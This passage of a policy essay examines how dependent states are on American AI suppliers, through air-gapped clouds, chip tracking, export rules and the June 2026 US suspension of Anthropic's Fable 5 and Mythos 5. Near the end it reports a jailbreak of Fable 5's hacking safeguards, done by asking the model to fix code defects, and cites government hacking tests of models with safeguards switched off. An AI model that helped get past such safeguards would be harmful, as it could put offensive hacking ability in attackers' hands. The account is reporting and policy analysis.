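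Twelve months is long enough for many wars. On the four tests, the arrangement gives a client about a year of endurance, a fair degree of permission and no renewal. The limit implies that some part of the system eventually depends on Google, so in a long dispute the supplier would only have to wait. These figures come from Google's own specification, and no client has yet had to rely on them in a real cut-off.

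### Isolated installations

Google also sells an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract to supply it to NATO's communications agency for classified work at the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. The data stay on NATO territory and under the agency's control. Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a similar deal some months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have ordered two physically separate installations in their own data centres and aim to have both working by the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*.

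If the naval staff ran a closed model such as Gemini on a system like this, their intercepts would never leave the building. Google couldn't read them or switch the model off remotely, because it would have no connection to the system. The client would pass the permission and secrecy tests as long as the system stayed isolated.

Nvidia's newest chips support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip processes them. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* explains that this protects both users' prompts and the Gemini models from unauthorised access or tampering. A state can therefore have a model's weights on its own premises without being able to read them or, presumably, move them to other machines.

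A customer may also depend on the supplier for hardware. Sambi (2026) writes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped version runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. A connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, but Google manages the software. The customer therefore has to choose between depending on Google for parts and depending on it for operation. Both versions can run open models as well as Gemini, so a cautious customer could install an open model beforehand and keep using it if it lost the right to run Gemini.

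German politicians have argued over how much this matters. heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* reports that the deal lasts ten years and is worth hundreds of millions of euros, and that critics from both government and opposition fear blackmail or a shutdown. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of parliament, pointed out that Microsoft had reportedly blocked an email account belonging to the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions. The parallel is weak because Microsoft ran that email service itself, whereas the Bundeswehr will run its own cloud. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat, made a better comparison with the F-35, which also works only for a while without its maker's support.

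Google and BWI, the Bundeswehr's IT company, reject the criticism. BWI says that its data centres have no direct connection to Google's systems and that its staff check updates carefully before installing them. Checks can show that an update works, but it is much harder to establish that a large piece of closed software does nothing else. Google wrote in *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a message to German officials, that the air-gapped cloud can in principle do without updates. If so, the installed version could keep working indefinitely on sound hardware. But Google made the claim while lobbying against a digital-sovereignty clause in a procurement bill, and "in principle" leaves open whether any licence or decryption key expires. A buyer should want the contract to settle this, because an expiry date would cut the time the system could run without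 Google from years to the months left on the licence.

### Chips and weights that the client owns

A state that has a readable copy of the weights and runs it on chips it bought outright depends on the supplier only for later support for the hardware and its software.

The buyer's most obvious need after delivery is spare parts. AI chips of this class are usually installed eight to a server, and a failed power supply or network card can stop the server while all eight chips still work. Technicians can often replace the failed part, if necessary with one from a dead server. They can't realistically repair the chip itself, because the manufacturer bonds its memory into the same package. New chips come from very few suppliers. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the sovereign infrastructure projects it tracks, and that American companies also supply servers, networking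 or cloud platforms to most of them.

Drivers are the programs through which a computer's operating system uses the chip. If the supplier cuts off a client, the drivers already installed keep working. But the client may be unable to run newer models that need newer software, or to get fixes for security flaws discovered later. Those flaws are less urgent on an isolated military network, because an attacker has to get into the network before exploiting them.

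Delivered chips may depend on software licences that expire. Nvidia's basic driver needs no paid licence, but the company sells much of its business software by subscription. Its software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines checks for a valid licence and restricts performance if it finds none. A state that built its systems around such products could lose part of its capacity when the subscription ran out, even if all its chips still worked.

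CNAS concludes from these dependencies that building national data centres to escape American clouds only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That seems right about renewal, since the state still can't replace the hardware it has, but it understates how much longer the state could keep operating after a cutoff. A cloud operator can stop the naval staff's work the same day, whereas a chip supplier's refusal to sell replacements has no effect until hardware fails.

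### Kill switches and location checks

All of this assumes that the chips contain no hidden means of disabling them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) states that the company's chips have none of these and never will. It argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to find, and cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks. Nvidia therefore had a large market to protect, but its argument about hackers is still a good one, and no public evidence contradicts its denial. However, a client can't fully verify the denial, just as an F-35 buyer can't fully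 check the aircraft without its source code.

In its statement, NVIDIA distinguishes hidden hardware controls from software that customers choose to install. It has since developed such software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the program reads data from the chips to monitor their health, integrity and number, and can also indicate which country they are in. It can't monitor the chips of customers who don't install it.

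The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make security mechanisms mandatory for certain advanced chips to stop smugglers from diverting them to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections at the approved site and electronic location checks.

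To check a chip's location electronically, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Timing replies to several servers narrows the area. The method can place a chip in a region or country, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judges that such checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust approach, at a feasible but non-trivial cost. It also warns of significant shortcomings that supporters have mostly overlooked. For a military client that keeps its chips where it said it would, an inspection could be more intrusive than an electronic check, since inspectors have to enter the building.

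The bill is not yet law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators would add it to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. In mid-November negotiators were still deciding whether and how to include the chip provisions, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

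The bill would give the American government more information about chips, but supporters say it wouldn't give it more power to disable them. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the law must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The group campaigns for the bill and was quoting an earlier version. The clause also doesn't forbid companies from building either control.

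Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once designed chips, has proposed going much further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him location tracking was feasible. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the same measures potentially infeasible, and Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account.

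Foster is concerned with smuggling, but an operating licence would work equally well against a lawful buyer. If every chip needed a new licence every ninety days, Washington could end a state's military use of AI within ninety days by not renewing the licences, even if the state owned its chips and weights. No country's chips are currently known to work this way, and states that buy chips before such a law takes effect would presumably be able to keep using those chips without a licence.

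### How long a stranded cluster would last

Without licences of that kind, endurance depends on how quickly the hardware fails. Suppose a state has 10,000 working chips when its supplier cuts it off, with no spares and no way to buy more. Each year a fraction f of the chips develops a fault, and local technicians manage to return a share r of those to service. The number still working after t years is

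N = 10,000 × (1 − f(1 − r))^t

The best-known public data for f come from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 58.7 per cent of them to the chips, including their memory. That is about 246 faults, equal to 1.5 per cent of the number of chips, or about 10 per cent a year at the same rate.

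This rate includes some faults that a restart clears, so the permanent loss could be well below 10 per cent. But Meta's cluster was fairly new, and chips may fail more often as they age, so the lower rows of the table double and triple the rate.

| Annual fault rate | Share repaired locally | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 9,800 | 9,604 | 9,412 |
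| 10% | 50% | 9,500 | 9,025 | 8,574 |
| 10% | None | 9,000 | 8,100 | 7,290 |
| 20% | None | 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,120 |
| 30% | None | 7,000 | 4,900 | 3,430 |

The calculation also assumes that the fault rate stays constant, that power, cooling and networks keep running, that technicians can regroup working chips into complete servers, and that useful output is proportional to the number of chips. It leaves out licence expiry and enemy attack, and an attack could easily matter more than all the ordinary faults together.

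How long the cluster lasts depends on how many chips the armed forces need. If they could manage with half the cluster, it would last about six and a half years at a 10 per cent annual loss and about three at 20 per cent. If a war raised their needs to 8,000 chips, the cluster would fall short after about two years at 10 per cent and after one at 20 per cent. Repairing half of the faults at the lower rate would extend the two years to more than four. A stock of spare parts and a few dozen good technicians might therefore give a client state more independence than another thousand chips would.

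For most plausible rates, the state's models would stop being useful against a well-supplied opponent before its hardware wore out. If the cost of developing frontier models kept multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, the range Woodward and Rogoyski give, developers would be spending 8 to 43 times as much on a model three years into the cut-off as at its start. By then, the stranded cluster might have lost a seventh of its chips. Spending doesn't measure capability and can't be compared directly with chip losses, but a difference this large still supports the conclusion.

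Tests of hacking ability show the same thing more directly. In the National Cyber Security Centre's results of March 2026, no public model completed the simulated attack. That July, British and American government testers ran models on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two exercises may not have been identical, and the July testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, a state that lost its supplier in March and defended its networks with the models it had then could have faced a much more capable attacker by the summer. At that point, a cluster of 10,000 chips losing 10 per cent a year would still have had more than 9,600 running.

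## Export rules that rank countries

A cluster's usefulness after a cut-off depends partly on how many chips the state bought beforehand, and American export rules can limit that number. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which would have set limits for most of the world. The department never enforced it, but the rule is still an unusually detailed public account of how much computing power the US government was prepared to let other states hold, and on what terms.

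### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but treated three groups of countries very differently. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 favoured destinations. Ten are EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these places could import chips for use there without a licence, after certifying that it would not pass them on to anyone outside the group.

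The bottom group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Officials would normally refuse applications to supply them. The middle group contained everyone else, roughly 150 countries, including close American partners such as Israel, Singapore and Poland, along with India, Switzerland and the Gulf monarchies. Officials would also consider where a buyer's parent company had its headquarters, so the Paris office of a Chinese firm would count as Chinese.

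### How many chips the middle group could buy

The rule measured chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,830.

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, which comes to about 49,900 H100s. TrendForce reports a figure of 49,901 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count towards the allocation. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterwards.

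Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the national allocation. A government could also double its allocation by giving Washington assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as commitments to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

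Data-centre operators could get far more chips if they won advance approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. An approved local operator could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by 2027, on top of the national allocation. An approved operator from a favoured country could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in any one country outside the favoured group, and up to 25 per cent across all such countries. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

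The table compares these limits with two American clusters, xAI's Colossus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Colossus had about 200,000 chips in March 2025, nearly all of them H100s or chips with the same TPP. In 2025, Oracle planned to install about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at the Abilene site by mid-2026. Each GB200 has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, so the planned total was equivalent to about a million H100s.

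| Route | Limit (million TPP) | H100 equivalents | Share of Colossus, 2025 | Share of Abilene, planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer for one year | 26.9 | 1,700 | under 1% | under 1% |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 25% | 5% |
| National allocation with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 50% | 10% |
| Approved local operator, by the end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 135% | 27% |

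A national allocation equal to a quarter of a leading cluster in 2025 would therefore have been about a twentieth of one in 2026. It would soon have been far too small to train the best models, even if the state had put every chip in one building.

The allocation would have been ample for many other purposes, including military ones. SK Telecom's consortium, for example, trained its large model with only about 3 per cent as many Nvidia chips as there were H100s in the allocation. Even a single year's small orders, 1,700 chips, might have been enough to run good models for sensitive government work. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, those chips would cost about $50 million to $85 million, which is within their range for a national inference capacity.

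### What the limits would have done to independence

The allocation would mainly have affected a state's ability to renew its stock of chips. It would have limited how many the state could add and might have made replacement harder, but it wouldn't have prevented the state from using chips it already held or made them fail sooner. BIS planned to count the chips it had licensed since 2025, apparently without subtracting any that later broke, although it did subtract broken chips for approved operators. If 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, a state that had used its whole allocation would lose about 5,000 in the first year and have to replace them through small orders or an approved operator.

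The conditions on approved operators would have affected the other tests more. Operators had to report their chips twice a year and let American officials conduct on-site reviews, and local operators also had to provide a list of their customers. An approved operator could not depend on advanced chips from China, the most obvious alternative supplier. It also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and in most countries the host government would be the most likely to seize them in a crisis.

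The guidelines also barred operators from having ties, including research agreements and joint activities, with any "military end users", not only the armed forces of hostile states. A separate clause barred operators from supporting the militaries of embargoed countries and any others that BIS told them posed an unacceptable risk. A host country's armed forces might therefore have been able to rent computing power from an approved operator but not to develop anything with that operator, and BIS could have ended the rental by notifying the operator.

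Under the rule, middle-group states could in effect choose between about 50,000 chips that they largely controlled and several times as many under American inspection. A defence ministry that cared about independence might sensibly have chosen the smaller supply.

### Model weights

The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Regulators would normally refuse licences to send these weights to users from outside the 18 favoured countries. Published weights were exempt. The threshold could also rise as published models improved, because the rule didn't control closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model.

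Users in the middle group of countries could still access a closed model over the internet, and an approved operator from a favoured country could store the model's weights in a data centre in those countries. The rule therefore allowed the arrangements that leave a client most vulnerable to being cut off, and mostly prevented clients from holding a frontier model's weights themselves.

The rule even covered models that a client trained itself. It treated closed weights from a training run of more than 10^26 operations as subject to American law if American chips had produced them. A middle-group state with its full allocation of 49,900 chips in one cluster could probably have passed that threshold in about two months. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate,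 the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and need about 5 million seconds, or 59 days. Read literally, the text required an Indian company to get an American licence before giving its own model to the Indian army, and officials would normally have refused it. The company could have avoided the control by publishing the weights, but then anyone could have used the model.

### The case for the rule and the objections

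The government's case was partly about weapons. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites a US intelligence community assessment that AI could enable advanced military applications and powerful cyber operations, and could help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction. The preamble argues that the same models could bring large benefits if trusted organisations ran them under secure conditions. A general limit would also have made smuggling harder, because a front company in a middle-group country could no longer have ordered tens of thousands of chips without attracting attention.

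On the day of the announcement, Nvidia complained that the outgoing administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret, and argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. European officials objected because the rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group, even though the EU has a single market and most of the 17 are in NATO. The European Commission replied that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

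CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that limits on American technology would push middle-group countries towards open models, to which China was the most active contributor, and help China build a rival set of AI technologies. It also argues that supporters of the limits underestimated the harm to countries such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026.

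CSIS is probably right about models, which a state can download and run on chips it already has. Chinese chips were a weaker threat, because Huawei's expected output is too small a fraction of Nvidia's for China to have replaced American hardware in many countries at once.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It also promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. On the same day, the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, which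 made the main alternative to Nvidia riskier for the countries that the rule would have restricted.

The rule's text stayed in the regulations for the eighteen months that the repeal took. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress and the Comptroller General required for its non-enforcement policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this made no practical difference to exporters. Companies were less certain about parts of the rule that restated older controls.

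On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company operated. This requirement dated from November 2023. According to Baker McKenzie, data-centre operators that had bought chips in good faith without the right licence could keep using them until BIS told them otherwise.

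The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed the country allocations, the approved-operator scheme and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS also still claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. That authority lets the US government control chips that an American firm designs and a Taiwanese firm makes.

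### What came after

The Trump administration made separate arrangements instead of one worldwide system. It agreed the largest sales with individual countries, most prominently the Gulf states. In January 2026 it also began to consider licences for some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

By the time of the January rule, policy had moved far from ranking countries by trust. CNAS (2026) calculated that the rule, which capped Chinese purchases at half of American ones, would let China buy up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It took estimated sales of two million H200s and assumed that 85 per cent had gone to American customers. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same TPP, so by that measure China's ceiling was about 17 times the whole three-year allocation that the diffusion rule had offered Poland or India. Actual sales could be far lower, because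 every shipment still needed a licence.

Officials drafted another worldwide rule early in 2026. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the diffusion rule, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported, and withdrew the draft in March.

The November rule ranks countries again, but more narrowly. It restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the Commerce Secretary had decided these five posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diverting chips elsewhere. Countries such as India and Poland have no national limit and generally need no licence.

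Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need the new licences in the five added countries if their suppliers file reports. The first monthly reporting date is 1 December, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The exemption lets an American cloud company bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This may reduce smuggling, but it also favours foreign-run clouds over locally owned ones, and foreign-run clouds are easier to cut off.

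Another part of the November rule restricts whom a data centre may serve. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

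Some data centres were already selling that much computing power to such companies when the rule appeared. They have 90 days to get a licence or, as Morrison Foerster explains, they may face restrictions on future exports. The US government can't easily remove chips from a data centre in Johor, but it can refuse to sell it any more. So a client that relies on the supplier to renew its chips also needs the supplier's permission for how it uses the ones it already has.

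### The American AI Exports Program

The administration has also tried to make American AI easier to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can help selected proposals with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The exporters still have to obey export controls.

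A package like this could suit a state that has money but few engineers, and it would probably be running sooner than one the state assembled itself. It also puts American suppliers at every layer, so if a state buys the whole package as a managed service, one decision in Washington could affect every layer at once. A state that had bought only the chips would lose only its hardware supply. The programme doesn't prevent a buyer from asking for local operation or a stored copy of the weights, so a buyer's exposure depends more on its contract than on the package's label.

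### Published limits and negotiated licences

A published limit has some advantages for the client over a negotiated deal, even though it allows fewer chips and the country has no say in it. All the countries in a group face the same terms, and officials have to change a regulation to make them worse. The diffusion rule directed readers to a website where they could see whether a country had used up its allocation. In a negotiation, each government bargains alone, usually without knowing what others have received, and the supplier can ask for concessions unrelated to chips.

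Suppose one state has a published limit of 50,000 chips and buys all of them within two years. Another negotiates 500,000 chips over five years, in yearly deliveries of 100,000. If Washington stops all exports after the second delivery, the first state has 50,000 chips and the second has 200,000, so the second is much better equipped for a war that begins the next day.

Before the cut-off, though, the second state was still waiting for 300,000 chips and may already have paid for the buildings and power stations to run them, so its government had a strong reason to avoid offending Washington. The first state had received all the chips it could expect until the next allocation, so a threat to withhold chips would have worried its government less.

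The negotiated licence therefore seems to make a client more dependent while deliveries continue, though it may leave the client stronger if they stop. The supplier's influence comes from chips not yet delivered, so it should weaken as a contract nears its end, unless the client wants a newer generation of chips, as most clients probably will.

Published limits have this advantage only if they stay in place, and the record so far is poor. Under the diffusion rule, officials would have reviewed the allocations every year, and most chip licences would have lasted only one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November rule without asking for comments beforehand, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerated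 evasion. Malaysian buyers faced a national limit in January 2025, were free of it by May, and needed individual licences from November 2026. A Malaysian company that began planning a large data centre under the first policy could be installing its chips under the third.

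## When access was withdrawn

Export rules on chips mostly affect what a state can buy next. In June 2026 the US government used the same body of law for the first time to stop people using AI models that were already in service. The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. Glasswing began in April with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and Defense One (2026) reports that it later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

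### Eighteen days of controls

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

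| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for more than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic and officials still discussing foreign members' access |

Bove (2026) gives the figure of more than 100 organisations in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign nationals who worked for those organisations or for Anthropic, but no foreign organisations. A Canadian engineer at an American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again several days before the Canadian government had any prospect of doing so.

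### The legal basis

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually comes before a regulation. BIS, the department's export-control agency, had earlier sent Nvidia such letters about chip sales to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that the Commerce Department cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no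 precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. The diffusion rule had covered a model's weights, which people who use the model over the internet never receive. BIS had long treated cloud software much like rented computing power. In advisory opinions up to 2014, it held that using such software from abroad was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred.

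The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled items. It was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needed new authority to reach remote use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power.

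Even with such a law, the department would have to show that the model is a controlled item. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the item could be controlled hacking tools, which some of a model's answers could help people build or use. On that reading, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers.

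No court had ruled on these legal questions when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, but its case was still pending. Anthropic chose to negotiate. The weakness of the legal argument for the order gave a client state little protection, because the letter took effect in an evening and a lawsuit takes at least weeks.

### The dispute over the flaw

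David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had previously led White House AI policy, set out the government's case in a post on X the day after the order. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around the Fable 5 safeguards that kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon has to count as serious, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked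 to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the flaw to it only verbally. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the defects. This turned up some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the exploit. Anthropic regarded this as routine defensive work. It also argued that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over flaws this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A spokesperson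 said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

Both sides accept that researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker. Anthropic's tests suggest that it would have helped very little, although the company ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. During the suspension, Anthropic produced a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. This gives some support to the officials who had asked for a fix. Lawfare criticised the company for dismissing the warning when officials first passed it on.

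An allied defence ministry would have lost access to the models regardless of who was right. It had no part in the argument and could not have repaired the safeguard.

### How allies reacted

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so its failure to get an exemption is fairly strong evidence that an alliance didn't guarantee access.

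The European Union had even less time with the technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked this days later. European officials then had to negotiate with Washington for access. Euronews (2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for tech sovereignty, challenging the Americans to find a more trusted partner than Europe. The order came as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

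President Macron raised the matter at the G7 summit in France the following week. He called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described its response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek as *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on particular models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

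The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence. Such a scheme would have helped Britain in June. But Washington would still decide who counts as trusted, and it might exclude a government that went to war against American wishes.

Many Europeans described the order as a kill switch. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues instead that the government wanted to deal with a safety problem, that export control was the only legal tool available, and that foreigners were affected because export law covers them. Americans lost the models too. The argument is convincing about motive, and nothing public suggests that Washington meant to punish Europe. It is less convincing about the effect, since the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American.

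### What the order did to military users

No military operation is publicly known to have stopped because of the order. The closest reported effect was at the US National Security Agency. Its red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing, according to an official cited by Defense One. That would have interrupted testing, but the official's account doesn't describe a failed mission.

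There is even less evidence from allied forces. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the organisations that lost access. Other reports don't confirm this, and the article contradicts itself about another body on the list, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the claim is doubtful. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the ban had direct implications for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. He was probably right that defence depends on such models in general, but any armed force is unlikely to have built either of these two into a weapon in the three days they were available.

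Users also had alternatives, since Claude Opus 4.8 and competing American models stayed available throughout. TechPlay's *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours* reports that allied governments kept Mythos Preview as well, though it is not a strong source. An analyst who normally used Fable 5 to summarise documents could have switched to a slightly worse model the same evening. A wartime order would probably be broader, because denying an opponent of American policy one model would achieve little if it could still use ten others.

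The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a government can cut off access without its allies' permission. The government needed only one letter, the company obeyed within hours, and no ally could prevent it. But because this cut-off lasted less than three weeks and removed only the newest offerings, it is poor evidence of how a long one would affect a force in combat.

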